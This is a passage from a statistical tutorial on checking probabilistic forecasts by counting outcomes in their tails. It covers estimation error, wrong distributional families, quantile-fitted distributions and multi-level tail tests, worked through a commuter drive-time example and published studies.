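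Leave-one-out checking removes the first problem. The analyst refits the model m times, omitting a different observation each time, and computes the omitted observation's PIT value from that fit. For normal data and Student t forecasts, each of these PIT values is exactly uniform, so the expected count is right.

With leave-one-out checking, the tail count still varies much less than a binomial count, so a binomial test will rarely reject. For the normal distribution, an observation's leave-one-out value is an increasing function of its ordinary standardised value, so the check is equivalent to applying a corrected cut-off to the ordinary values. Simulating data sets from the fitted model and repeating the leave-one-out procedure on each gives a suitable reference distribution.

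### Refitting as outcomes arrive

*Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk* (Escanciano and Olmo, 2007) compares three ways to fit a model whose forecasts are checked in the order they were made. A fixed scheme fits the model once. The other two refit it before each forecast, using the most recent m outcomes in a rolling scheme and all the outcomes so far in a recursive scheme.

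For each scheme, Escanciano and Olmo derive the variance of the tail count when both the training and test sets are large. They split the departure of the count from its expected value into three parts: chance variation that would exist with known parameters, estimation risk, and model risk, which disappears if the model is right. In the fixed scheme, a correct model's count has the variance

n[p(1 − p) + (n/m)K],

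where K measures how strongly errors in the parameters change the tail probability. For a normal distribution with constant parameters, K = φ(z)²(1 + z²/2), which is 0.056 for a 10% tail. The next table applies their formulas to this case, assuming maximum likelihood estimates. The percentages are the rates at which an uncorrected two-sided 5% test rejects a correct model.

| Scheme | Variance relative to binomial, n = m | False rejections, n = m | Variance relative to binomial, n = 4m | False rejections, n = 4m |
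|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.62 | 12% | 3.49 | 29% |
| Recursive | 1.00 | 5% | 1.00 | 5% |
| Rolling | 0.79 | 2.8% | 0.48 | 0.5% |

Rolling refits make the count less variable than a binomial one because, after several late drives, the fitted distribution moves up and widens, which makes further drives in the upper tail less likely. In the recursive scheme, this feedback exactly offsets the estimation error that the forecasts share.

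For normal data, the recursive scheme works even in small samples if the forecaster uses Student t distributions. A new drive's deviation from the mean of the earlier drives, divided by their estimated standard deviation, is independent of the mean and standard deviation of all the drives including the new one. Later forecasts depend on those drives only through that mean and standard deviation, so later PIT values are independent of earlier ones. The PIT values are also uniform, so the exact binomial test applies without correction. A forecaster who can refit with little computation has good reason to check forecasts this way.

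### Whether the test should allow for estimation error

Escanciano and Olmo argue that a test which ignores estimation error uses the wrong critical values. They propose dividing the surplus or shortfall by a standard deviation that includes the estimation term. They simulated returns from a GARCH model, in which today's volatility depends on yesterday's return and volatility. For a 5% tail, with 250 training days and 500 test days, they estimated that an uncorrected test at the 5% significance level would reject a correct model about 14% of the time. The corrected test's rejection rate was closer to 5%, and its power against six wrong models was generally similar or higher.

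Escanciano and Olmo also tested a GARCH model on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 2000 to 2006, using five periods, each with 250 days for fitting and 250 for testing. In the third period, four returns fell below the 5% quantile, against 12.5 expected. The uncorrected statistic was −2.47 (p = 0.014), which suggests that the model overstated the risk and would have made a bank hold too much capital. The corrected statistic was −1.73 (p = 0.083). The correction relies on a large-sample approximation, which they warn is poor for the 1% tails that bank supervisors have traditionally used.

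In *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, Gordy and McNeil (2019) test against an ideal forecaster whose models are "correctly specified, perfectly estimated", instead of correcting for estimation error. They acknowledge that this is a high standard, but they write from the point of view of a regulator. Since 2013, US banks have had to report a PIT value for each trading day, but the regulator does not see the model behind it or know how the bank estimated the model. Corrections like Escanciano and Olmo's need that information.

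Besides lack of information, there are two arguments for the stricter test. Someone who relies on a forecast whose tails are too thin suffers the same losses whether the cause is a bad model or a small training set. The correction also loosens the test most for forecasters who used the least data. By the fixed-scheme formula, when the test set is four times the size of the training set, a corrected test of a 10% tail allows a departure 1.9 times as large as an uncorrected test does.

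But every fitted model contains some estimation error, so with enough outcomes the stricter test rejects them all. A rejection is then weak evidence that the forecaster chose the wrong model, and replacing the model could make the forecasts worse.

Once a model has been fitted, its tail count is binomial with whatever tail share that fit has, so the ordinary test is valid for checking the probabilities the forecaster issued and deciding whether to rely on them. The correction is needed to judge whether the model family or the fitting method is sound, because a sound method will sometimes produce a poor fit. In the S&P 500 example, the bank's quantiles may well have been too cautious that year even though the GARCH model was adequate.

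### Calibrating priors for extremes

Estimation error matters most for rare events, where the relative excess is largest. Climate scientists often describe rare events by their return period. A 100-year temperature has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) measured how often new values exceed such levels when researchers estimate them with plug-in distributions.

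They simulated 5,000 training sets of 50 annual values from each of 12 models, fitted the correct family to each set by maximum likelihood, and averaged the true probability of exceeding the fitted level. The table shows these averages, converted back into return periods, for two of the models, the normal and generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions.

| Stated return period | Actual, normal | Actual, GEV |
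|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 years | 36 years |
| 100 years | 74 years | 59 years |
| 150 years | 106 years | 76 years |
| 200 years | 135 years | 89 years |

The GEV distribution does worse because its third parameter, which sets the shape of the tail, is hard to estimate from 50 values. Jewson and colleagues give the example of a government that manages 1,000 flood defences, each designed to fail with a probability of 1% a year. The government would plan for ten failures a year, but it should expect about 17 if engineers had set the design levels with GEV plug-in distributions like those in the simulation.

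Jewson and colleagues use a Bayesian remedy. They start with a prior distribution for the parameters, update it with the training data, and average the forecast over the parameter values that remain plausible. They choose the prior for its effect on calibration rather than to express beliefs, and call it a calibrating prior.

For some families of distributions, a theorem shows that the right Haar prior makes the tail shares exactly correct on average over training sets. The family must have a set of transformations, such as shifting and rescaling, in which exactly one transformation turns any given member into any other. For the normal distribution, this prior is proportional to 1/σ, and the resulting forecast is the Student t distribution above.

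The exponential distribution shows why the result can be exact. If S is the sum of m training values, the Bayesian forecast's cut-off for an upper tail of probability p is S(p^(−1/m) − 1). For any positive constant c, the chance that a new value exceeds cS is (1 + c)⁻ᵐ, whatever the true mean. The forecast's cut-off has c = p^(−1/m) − 1, which makes this chance equal to p.

The theorem does not cover the GEV distribution, because shifting and rescaling cannot change its shape parameter. Of the priors Jewson and colleagues tried, the best was proportional to 1/σ and treated all values of the shape parameter as equally likely. Its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated with 100 training values, slightly too cautious with 50 in their main example, and less accurate with 25. With 25 values from a GEV distribution whose upper tail was short, a normal distribution with its right Haar prior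 gave better calibrated forecasts than the GEV distribution. When there are too few data to estimate the right family, a simpler one can be the better choice even if it is wrong.

Jewson and colleagues then reanalysed 122 years of annual maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands to estimate how rare the 2018 heatwave would be in the climate of 2022. Their models let temperatures rise with global warming. A GEV distribution fitted by maximum likelihood gave a return period of 90 years, while the same family with the calibrating prior gave 34 years. The normal and logistic distributions with their right Haar priors gave 44 and 52 years. The heatwave is much less exceptional under all three calibrated estimates than under the plug-in estimate. The calibrated estimates still differ by up to a factor of 1.5, because a prior for the parameters cannot correct a wrong choice of family.

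## How the assumed distributional family changes the tail counts

A forecaster can know the mean and variance exactly and still get the tail counts wrong, because distributional families divide the same variance differently between centre and tails. As shown earlier, if the forecast is F and the outcomes follow G, the true share of outcomes below the forecast's α-quantile is

G(F⁻¹(α)).

Similarly, the expected share of outcomes in an upper tail with nominal share p is 1 − G(F⁻¹(1 − p)). Kratz and colleagues use this formula to study a bank that gets the mean and standard deviation right but assumes the wrong distributional shape.

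### A normal forecast of heavy-tailed outcomes

Suppose the forecast is normal and the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same mean and variance. Here the heavy tails belong to the outcomes themselves, whereas the Student t forecasts of the previous section allowed for estimation error. For this distribution, the share of outcomes more than z standard deviations above the mean has a simple formula:

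(1/π)[arctan(1/z) − z/(1 + z²)].

A nominal 10% tail starts at z = 1.28, where the formula gives 5.7%. The table adds other cut-offs and a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has lighter tails. Both distributions are symmetric, so the lower-tail shares are the same.

| Nominal upper tail | True share, 5 degrees of freedom | True share, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
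| 10% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.52% | 0.64% |

If a forecast is normal but the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with the same variance, the forecast looks too wide in a test of its 10% tail and too narrow in a test of its 1% tail. With 3 degrees of freedom, the true and nominal tail shares are equal at 2.10 standard deviations from the mean, where both are 1.8%. With 5 degrees of freedom, they are equal at 1.89 standard deviations, where both are 2.9%. A coverage test at the threshold where the shares are equal cannot detect the wrong family, however many outcomes it uses.

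For outcomes only slightly heavier-tailed than the normal, a series expansion gives the crossing point. Let κ be the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution. The true upper tail share exceeds the nominal one by approximately

φ(z) · κ(z³ − 3z)/24,

where φ is the standard normal density. This is zero at z = √3, or 1.73 standard deviations, where the tail share is 4.2%. The commonly used 5% and 2.5% tails are therefore close to the point where a check is blind to mildly heavy tails.

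With 1,000 outcomes and 3 degrees of freedom, a tester would find about 57 outcomes in the 10% upper tail instead of the expected 100, which is overwhelming evidence that the forecast is too wide. The 1% tail would hold about 14 instead of 10, and a correct forecast produces 14 or more about 13% of the time. The 0.1% tail would hold about six instead of one, which a correct forecast almost never produces.

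A forecaster who looked only at the 10% tails might narrow the forecast. Reducing its standard deviation by 26% would put exactly 10% of outcomes in each of those tails, but each 1% tail would then contain 2.9% of outcomes and each 0.1% tail would contain 1.4%, 14 times its nominal share.

This matters in banking because supervisors now base capital on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. In Kratz and colleagues' table, the 97.5% quantile is 1.96 standard deviations for the normal distribution but only 1.84 for the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, so a bank that assumes normal losses looks cautious at that level. But the average loss beyond that quantile is 2.34 standard deviations for the normal and 2.91 for the Student t, so the bank would underestimate it by a fifth. In their simulations, a one-sided test for too many losses beyond the 97.5% quantile rejected the incorrect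 normal model less often than the correct model.

A histogram of PIT values shows more of the pattern. Diebold and colleagues issued standard normal forecasts for simulated heavy-tailed returns and got a "butterfly" shape, with a bump in the middle and a wing on each side. The Student t with 3 degrees of freedom has a higher density than the normal forecast in the central 47% of the forecast distribution and in the outermost 0.27% on each side, so more outcomes fall there than the forecast predicts. A 20-bin histogram for this t distribution would show the bump but no wings, because each end bin would hold 3.3% of the outcomes instead of 5%. The wings that Diebold and colleagues saw probably also reflect the changing volatility of their returns, which can make the variance in a test period larger than the forecast assumes.

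Crossing curves can also be misleading in checks designed for extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) plots a measure that combines how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with how far they exceed it. For a Student t forecast with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail is too heavy, the combined curve crosses the diagonal and looks reasonably well calibrated, although separate checks of exceedance frequency and size both show substantial errors.

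### A normal forecast of skewed outcomes

Drive times are more likely to be skewed than symmetric, because a jam can add an hour but an empty road can save only a few minutes. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed) with a median of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale. The mean drive time is then 31.0 minutes, and the standard deviation is 7.9 minutes. The table shows where these drive times fall under a normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation.

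| Nominal share of each tail | True lower share | True upper share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |

At nominal levels of 10% or less, the lower tail has too few outcomes because the normal forecast allows for very short drives that never happen, and the upper tail has too many because the forecast underestimates long delays. A forecast that is too low would produce the same pattern, but this forecast's mean is exactly right. At 25% the pattern reverses, and the forecast looks too high. The observed share equals the nominal level at 12.5% in the upper tail and at 19.5% in the lower tail.

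For small skewness γ, an expansion like the one for kurtosis gives an upper-tail surplus of about φ(z) · γ(z² − 1)/6 and an equal lower-tail shortfall, so central coverage hardly changes, as with a small shift. Both differences change sign at one standard deviation, where the nominal tail share is 15.9%.

Severe skewness can leave too few observations in both 10% tails. *Analyzing lognormal data* simulates drug potencies whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.39. A normal forecast with the same mean and variance would put 34% of its probability below zero, but potencies cannot be negative. Its lower 10% tail would therefore contain no observations and its upper 10% tail only 4.4% of them, so the forecast would look too wide on both sides. However, its upper 1% tail would contain 2.0% of observations, twice the expected share.

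### What a log transformation changes

Changing the units or scale of a forecast does not change its PIT values, provided that the outcome changes in the same way. Let h be a strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm. The forecast distribution for h(Y) is F(h⁻¹(·)), so the PIT value of the transformed outcome is

F(h⁻¹(h(y))) = F(y).

The tail counts therefore stay the same, and so do the results of every test based on them. A strictly decreasing transformation, such as converting drive times into average speeds, turns each PIT value u into 1 − u, so the lower-tail and upper-tail counts swap.

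So taking logarithms helps only if the commuter does it before fitting and then fits a normal distribution to the logarithms, which amounts to assuming a lognormal distribution for the minutes. Plotting an already issued normal forecast in minutes on a log scale does not repair it. In the example above, the lognormal 10% and 90% quantiles are 21.8 and 41.3 minutes (the median divided and multiplied by 1.38), compared with 20.9 and 41.0 under the normal forecast. Raising the lower cut-off by less than a minute increases the share of drives below it from 7.4% to 10%.

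*Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* gives a real example, the concentration of a chemical in honey. A normal distribution fitted to the measurements puts 20% of its probability below zero, so no honey sample could have a PIT value under 0.20, and the lower 10% tail would always be empty. A normal distribution fits the log-transformed measurements well.

### Why "10% in each tail" is safer than "two standard deviations"

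The expected 10% in each tail does not depend on the distributional family. If the forecast is correct and continuous, the outcome distribution G equals the forecast distribution F, so G(F⁻¹(0.10)) = 0.10 whether F is normal, lognormal or any other continuous distribution. The share of outcomes expected within a fixed number of standard deviations of the mean varies with the family, as the next table shows for one, two and three standard deviations when the forecast is exactly right.

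| Correct distribution | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 81.8% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Uniform | 57.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential | 86.5% | 95.0% | 98.2% |

Someone who expects 68% of outcomes within one standard deviation of the mean would judge a correct exponential forecast much too wide. Three of the four distributions have nearly the same coverage within two standard deviations, which may explain why the rule seems to work so widely. But for the exponential distribution, all of the 5% outside that range is in the upper tail.

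The blog post *Use Normal Predictions* recommends using the 68–95–99.7 rule to choose the width of a forecast. To check calibration, it divides each error by the forecast standard deviation and takes the root mean square of the results, which should be close to 1. In its two examples, a forecast of Joe Biden's vote share was 0.67 standard deviations too high, and one of Danish COVID-19 deaths was 2.36 too high. The root mean square of these two errors is 1.73, so the post suggests making future intervals 73% wider.

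The expected mean square is 1 for any forecast with the right mean and variance, so this check cannot detect a wrong family. A normal forecast of the Student t outcomes above would pass on average, even though its tails are wrong. The check is also unreliable for heavy-tailed outcomes. With 3 degrees of freedom, the squared errors have infinite variance, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate the result.

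The post's remedy for forecasts that are not normal is to convert the PIT value F(y) into a normal score, Φ⁻¹(F(y)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the forecast is correct and continuous, these scores are standard normal whatever its family, so the two-standard-deviation rule applies.

### Bounded outcomes and mixtures

A normal forecast gives some probability to impossible values when the quantity is a proportion or cannot be negative. Suppose the share of a drive that the commuter spends standing still averages 10% and follows a beta distribution, a family for values between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 and 9. A normal forecast with the same mean and variance has 13% of its probability below zero. Its 10% quantile is negative, so the lower tail bin is always empty. But 11.2% of drives fall in its upper 10% tail and 3.5% in its upper 1% tail, so the empty lower bin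 does not mean that the forecast is too wide overall.

Outcomes can also come from a mixture of situations. If the commuter forecasts a winter drive before knowing the weather, the forecast might give 90% weight to the ordinary distribution, with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, and 10% weight to the snow-day distribution, with mean 55 and standard deviation 20. As *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) notes, the PIT value of a weighted mixture of normals is the weighted sum of their PIT values. For a 38-minute drive, that is 0.9 × 0.945 + 0.1 × 0.198 = 0.870.

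A mixture's quantiles cannot be found by taking the weighted average of its components' quantiles. The 99% quantiles of the two components are 41.6 and 101.5 minutes, and their weighted average is 47.6 minutes, but 6.5% of drives would take longer than that, mostly on snow days. The mixture's 99% quantile is 80.6 minutes.

Replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution gives a mean of 32.5 minutes and a standard deviation of 10.9. The lower 10% tail then contains 1.3% of drives and the upper 10% tail contains 6.7%, so the forecast looks too wide, but the upper 1% tail contains 4.4%. A reader of *Use Normal Predictions* raises the same problem with the vote-share forecast. Months before the election, there was perhaps a 1% to 5% chance that Biden would die or otherwise leave the race, but the normal forecast gave almost no probability to the tiny vote share that would follow. The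 reader suggests using a weighted sum of normal curves.

### Distributions fitted to a few quantiles

Some forecasters state only a few quantiles, and an analyst then fits a distribution to them. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that infinitely many distributions match any finite set of quantiles, and that only the choice of a family makes the answer unique. For a normal distribution, two quantiles are enough. If Q(a) and Q(b) are the stated quantiles and z(a) and z(b) the matching standard normal ones, then

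σ = (Q(b) − Q(a))/(z(b) − z(a)) and μ = Q(a) − σz(a).

Fitting a Student t distribution with unknown degrees of freedom requires at least three well-spaced quantile levels, including some in the tails, because quantiles near the median carry little information about how heavy the tails are.

In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling (2008) considers an expert whose stated median and quartiles match a standard normal distribution. A Student t with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, also fit them exactly. The next table restates the example as drive times, with a median of 30 minutes and quartiles of 27 and 33.

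| Fitted family | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 35.7 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 36.1 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Cauchy | 39.2 minutes | 125 minutes |

If an analyst fits a normal distribution by matching the quartiles and the true distribution is the Student t, 11.3% of drives fall in the forecast's upper 10% tail and 2.7% in its upper 1% tail. If the true distribution is the Cauchy, the shares are 15.4% and 9.0%. This forecast is too narrow at both cut-offs, unlike the earlier normal forecast with a matching variance. The fitting method determines where the true and nominal shares cross, and matching the quartiles puts the crossing at 25%.

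Asking experts for more quantiles can still leave the choice of distribution wide open. Gosling adds the 10th and 90th percentiles, but allows each stated percentile to be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by 0.05 standard deviations. Almost any symmetric distribution with a single peak then still fits, including, in the drive-time example, a Cauchy distribution with a 99% quantile of about 106 minutes. Gosling recommends showing experts what the fitted distribution implies and asking whether they want to revise their answers, though this cannot make their judgements exact.

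Despite these problems, most analysts choose a family. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and found that 33 ended with a parametric distribution. Researchers often appeared to keep poorly fitting families for mathematical convenience. According to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), a standard method is to choose the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the elicited and fitted cumulative probabilities.

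When an expert states more quantiles than the distribution has parameters, the fitted distribution may not pass through them. Suppose an expert gives 22, 30 and 45 minutes as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the time a drive will take. A normal distribution fitted by minimising the squared errors in minutes has its 90% quantile at 43.8. Counting drives over 43.8 minutes tests the analyst's fit, so a test of the expert's 90% quantile should count drives over 45 minutes instead.

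The choice of quantiles also matters. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) fitted beta distributions to experts' 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Its shorter method, which used only the most likely value and the 95% quantile, gave wider intervals.

### Extending a forecast beyond its last quantile

Forecasts made of many quantiles have the same problem beyond their outermost quantiles. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) uses epidemic forecasts with 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. It reconstructs each tail from a parametric family, with the location and scale chosen to match the two most extreme quantiles on that side. The resulting distribution matches every submitted quantile, so the choice of family affects a test at 0.1% but not a test at any submitted level. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for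 forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses the same approach with normal tails.

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t₀*, show how much tail counts can depend on the way a model's quantiles are extended into the tails. Their neural forecasting model outputs only the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. If a user requests a 1% quantile, the released software returns the 10% quantile. In a test on 97 forecasting tasks, 10.9% of outcomes fell below this supposed 1% quantile. Adding exponential tails through the two outermost quantiles on each side reduced the share to 1.6%. The quantiles between 10% and 90% did not change, so a check with 10% tails would give the same result for both versions.

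An exponential lower tail makes the quantile a straight-line function of the logarithm of its level. With Q(α) as the α-quantile, this gives

Q(0.01) = Q(0.10) − [Q(0.25) − Q(0.10)] · ln 10/ln 2.5.

The next table shows the true share of outcomes below the supposed 1% quantile under three rules, each applied to a forecast whose 10% and 25% quantiles are exactly right.

| Rule for the tail | Outcomes are normal | Outcomes are Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
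|---|---|---|
| Return the 10% quantile | 10% | 10% |
| Normal tail | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Exponential tail | 0.25% | 1.6% |

No rule suits both kinds of outcome. *Foundation Model Forecasts* states that extending the tails requires assumptions "not contained in the quantile forecast". It advises users who need quantiles below 1% or above 99% to retrain the model to produce them.

### Choosing the family on the test set

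Because the family affects the tail counts so much, it is reasonable to try several and keep the one with the flattest PIT histogram. *Adding Uncertainty to Neural Network Regression Tasks in the Geosciences* (2021) describes researchers who compared PIT histograms to find the distribution type with the best calibration, and Gneiting and colleagues also propose using calibration checks to select models. However, the outcomes used to choose the family cannot then provide an independent test of that choice.

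Suppose the commuter has two candidate families and 40 test drives. The true share of drives in the upper 10% tail is 5% for the first family and 20% for the second. The two-sided exact test from earlier rejects a forecast if no drives or at least nine fall in the tail. The first family passes 87% of the time and the second 59%, but at least one of them passes 98% of the time. A commuter who keeps whichever family passes will almost always have a forecast that passed the test, even though both families' upper-tail shares are wrong by a factor of two.

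A family with an adjustable shape makes this worse, because the commuter can tune the shape until the count matches the expected number. If the tuned forecast puts its 90% quantile at the fifth-longest of the 40 drives, four drives exceed it, as expected. But the true share of drives above that point follows a Beta(5, 36) distribution across test sets, and lies between about 5% and 21% nine times out of ten.

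The solution is to choose the family and fix its parameters with the training data, before looking at the test outcomes. Diebold and colleagues selected their model's structure using 4,133 days of returns on the S&P 500 share index, froze the fitted model, and tested it on the next 4,298 days. With normal errors, the histogram of probability integral transforms still had a slight butterfly shape, and a version with Student t errors did slightly better. Anyone who switched to the Student t version because of that comparison would need later returns to test it.

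When there is too little data for a separate test set, cross-validation can help, but the forecaster must choose the family again within each training fold. Choosing the family once from all the data and cross-validating only its parameters would let the held-out outcomes influence the forecast.

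## Tests that look further into the tail

A tail count doesn't measure how far outcomes lie beyond a quantile, so a drive one second longer than the forecast's 90% quantile counts the same as a drive of three hours. Yet the most extreme outcomes often have the worst consequences. The table gives two possible versions of the 40 drives in the main example.

| PIT value | Expected count | Version A | Version B |
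|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.90 to 0.925 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.925 to 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 to 0.975 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 0.975 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Both versions have eight drives in the upper tail, so the earlier tests cannot distinguish them. In version A, late drives are twice as common as the forecast implied, but when the commuter is late, the delays are not longer than expected. In version B, all the extra late drives lie beyond the 97.5% quantile, which is 39.8 minutes on an ordinary weekday.

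### Several cut-offs in one tail

The simplest remedy is to add cut-offs within the tail and apply Pearson's statistic to all the bins, as in the three-bin test. N cut-offs give N + 1 bins and N degrees of freedom. The statistic is 16.4 for version B (p = 0.002) and 4.4 for version A (p = 0.35), although the score test of version A's eight late drives alone gave p = 0.035. Extra bins help when outcomes are wrongly spaced within the tail, but they weaken the evidence when the only problem is too many outcomes in the tail.

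The chi-squared approximation is poor here because each tail bin has an expected count of only one. Nass's correction replaces it with a better one. If the bins have nominal shares p₀ to p_N, Pearson's statistic S has mean N under a correct forecast, and its variance is

V = 2N − (N² + 4N + 1)/n + (1/n) Σ 1/pⱼ.

A chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom has variance 2N, and small bins inflate the variance of S above this through the sum of 1/pⱼ. Nass multiplies S by c = 2N/V and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with cN degrees of freedom. For the 40 drives, V is 11.2 instead of 8, and the correction raises the p-value for version B from 0.002 to 0.007. The exact p-value, found by adding up multinomial probabilities, is 0.014, twice the corrected value.

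For small test sets, Khalaf, Leccadito and Urga (2022), in *Multilevel and Tail Risk Management*, recommend simulation. If the forecast is correct, each outcome has a known probability of falling between two neighbouring cut-offs, independently of earlier outcomes. The tester can therefore simulate thousands of test sets, compute the same statistic for each, and rank the observed statistic among them. This gives a valid p-value for any statistic that depends only on which cut-offs each outcome exceeded, and the tester doesn't need to know the forecaster's model.

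### How much power the extra cut-offs add

Kratz and colleagues wanted a simple check on the average loss beyond the 97.5% quantile, on which bank capital now depends. This average loss is roughly the mean of the 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% quantiles. For a standard normal distribution, the mean of the four quantiles is 2.19 and the average loss is 2.34. If a model gets all four quantiles right, its estimate of the average loss is probably sound. Their tests therefore divide the top 2.5% of the forecast into N bins of equal probability.

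They compared Pearson's test and Nass's correction with a likelihood-ratio test. Instead of estimating every bin's probability separately, this test assumes that the true probability of falling below the cut-off with nominal level αⱼ is

θⱼ = Φ((Φ⁻¹(αⱼ) − μ)/σ).

A correct forecast has μ = 0 and σ = 1. The test fits μ and σ to the bin counts and compares the maximised likelihood with the likelihood at μ = 0 and σ = 1. It has two degrees of freedom however many bins there are, so adding bins does not reduce its power as it does in Pearson's test.

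In the simulations, the forecast was always standard normal. The outcomes came from a normal distribution, a Student t with 5 or 3 degrees of freedom, or a skewed Student t with 3 degrees of freedom and a longer upper tail, all with mean 0 and variance 1. Kratz and colleagues drew 10,000 test sets of each size and tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 cut-offs. The table shows how often five of the tests rejected the forecast. The single-count test is a one-sided score test at the 99% quantile, the most powerful single-count test they tried.

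| Outcomes | True distribution | Single count | Pearson, 4 cut-offs | Nass, 4 cut-offs | Likelihood ratio, 4 cut-offs | Likelihood ratio, 8 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Normal (forecast correct) | 4.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 17.7% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 21.6% |
| | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 13.5% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 24.4% | 35.4% |
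| | Skewed Student t | 31.2% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 46.5% |
| 500 | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 22.4% | 22.1% | 20.5% | 26.9% | 36.6% |
| | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 16.2% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 44.2% | 58.6% |
| | Skewed Student t | 44.2% | 50.7% | 47.6% | 59.3% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 33.0% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 46.4% | 61.8% |
| | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 22.3% | 55.6% | 54.1% | 75.4% | 87.7% |
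| | Skewed Student t | 66.2% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| 2,000 | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.6% | 77.4% | 89.5% |
| | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 41.4% | 91.0% | 90.5% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| | Skewed Student t | 92.9% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

With 250 outcomes, the expected count in each of the four tail bins is only 1.6, and the extra cut-offs add little. Only the likelihood-ratio test with eight cut-offs rejects each of the three wrong forecasts more often than the single count does. Part of this advantage comes from rejecting too readily, since the test also rejects 6.5% of correct forecasts. With 1,000 outcomes, every multi-level test in the table outperforms the single count.

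Kratz and colleagues recommend using at least four cut-offs. They suggest Pearson's test with four cut-offs if the test has to be easy to explain, Nass's test with four or eight if the false-rejection rate matters most, and the likelihood-ratio test if power matters most, provided there are at least 500 outcomes. Pearson's test rejects too many correct forecasts with eight or more cut-offs. Kratz and colleagues also advise banks to use test periods longer than 250 days.

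In a second experiment, the forecasters estimated their models from the latest 250 outcomes and refitted them after every ten new outcomes. When outcomes followed a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, Pearson's test over 1,000 outcomes rejected a fitted normal model 46% of the time with two cut-offs and 72% of the time with four.

Kratz and colleagues also tested forecasts of daily losses on the S&P 500 share index in ten four-year periods. In 2008–2011, 15 losses exceeded the 99% quantile of a model with changing volatility and Student t errors, against ten expected. A test of that count alone did not reject the model (p = 0.06), but the likelihood-ratio test with eight cut-offs rejected it decisively. The multi-level test gained from covering the less extreme part of the tail. A single count at the 97.5% quantile would also have rejected the model, since 48 losses exceeded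 it against 25 expected, but with the multi-level test the tester does not have to guess in advance which cut-off will reveal the fault.

### Berkowitz's censored-normal test

As the number of cut-offs grows, the bins shrink until the test uses the exact position of every tail outcome. Kratz and colleagues show that their likelihood-ratio test then becomes the test Berkowitz proposed in 2001. That test converts each PIT value U into its normal score, z = Φ⁻¹(U), which should be standard normal. It keeps the exact scores above a cut-off c and censors those below it, meaning that it uses only their number.

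If k of the n scores are at or below c, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(μ, σ) = k ln Φ((c − μ)/σ) + Σ ln[φ((z − μ)/σ)/σ],

where the sum runs over the scores above c. The test statistic is 2[ℓ(μ̂, σ̂) − ℓ(0, 1)], with μ̂ and σ̂ the values that maximise ℓ. Under a correct forecast it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

The fitted μ and σ describe only the tail, so a nonzero μ does not necessarily mean that the whole forecast is biased. The earlier normal forecast of Student t outcomes with 3 degrees of freedom was centred correctly, but the true shares beyond its 90% and 99.9% quantiles were 5.7% and 0.64%. Normal scores with mean −1.9 and standard deviation 2.0 would give both shares. The mean is negative because too few outcomes fall just beyond the 90% quantile, and the standard deviation is large because too many fall further out.

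Tests that use exact positions need fewer outcomes. Against the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, the likelihood-ratio test with four cut-offs needed 1,000 outcomes for 70% power, while 500 were enough with 32 or more cut-offs, which makes the test close to Berkowitz's. But the forecaster has to supply accurate probabilities far into the tail. An ensemble of 50 weather simulations can't provide them, because an outcome slightly above its highest member gets the same rank as one far above it.

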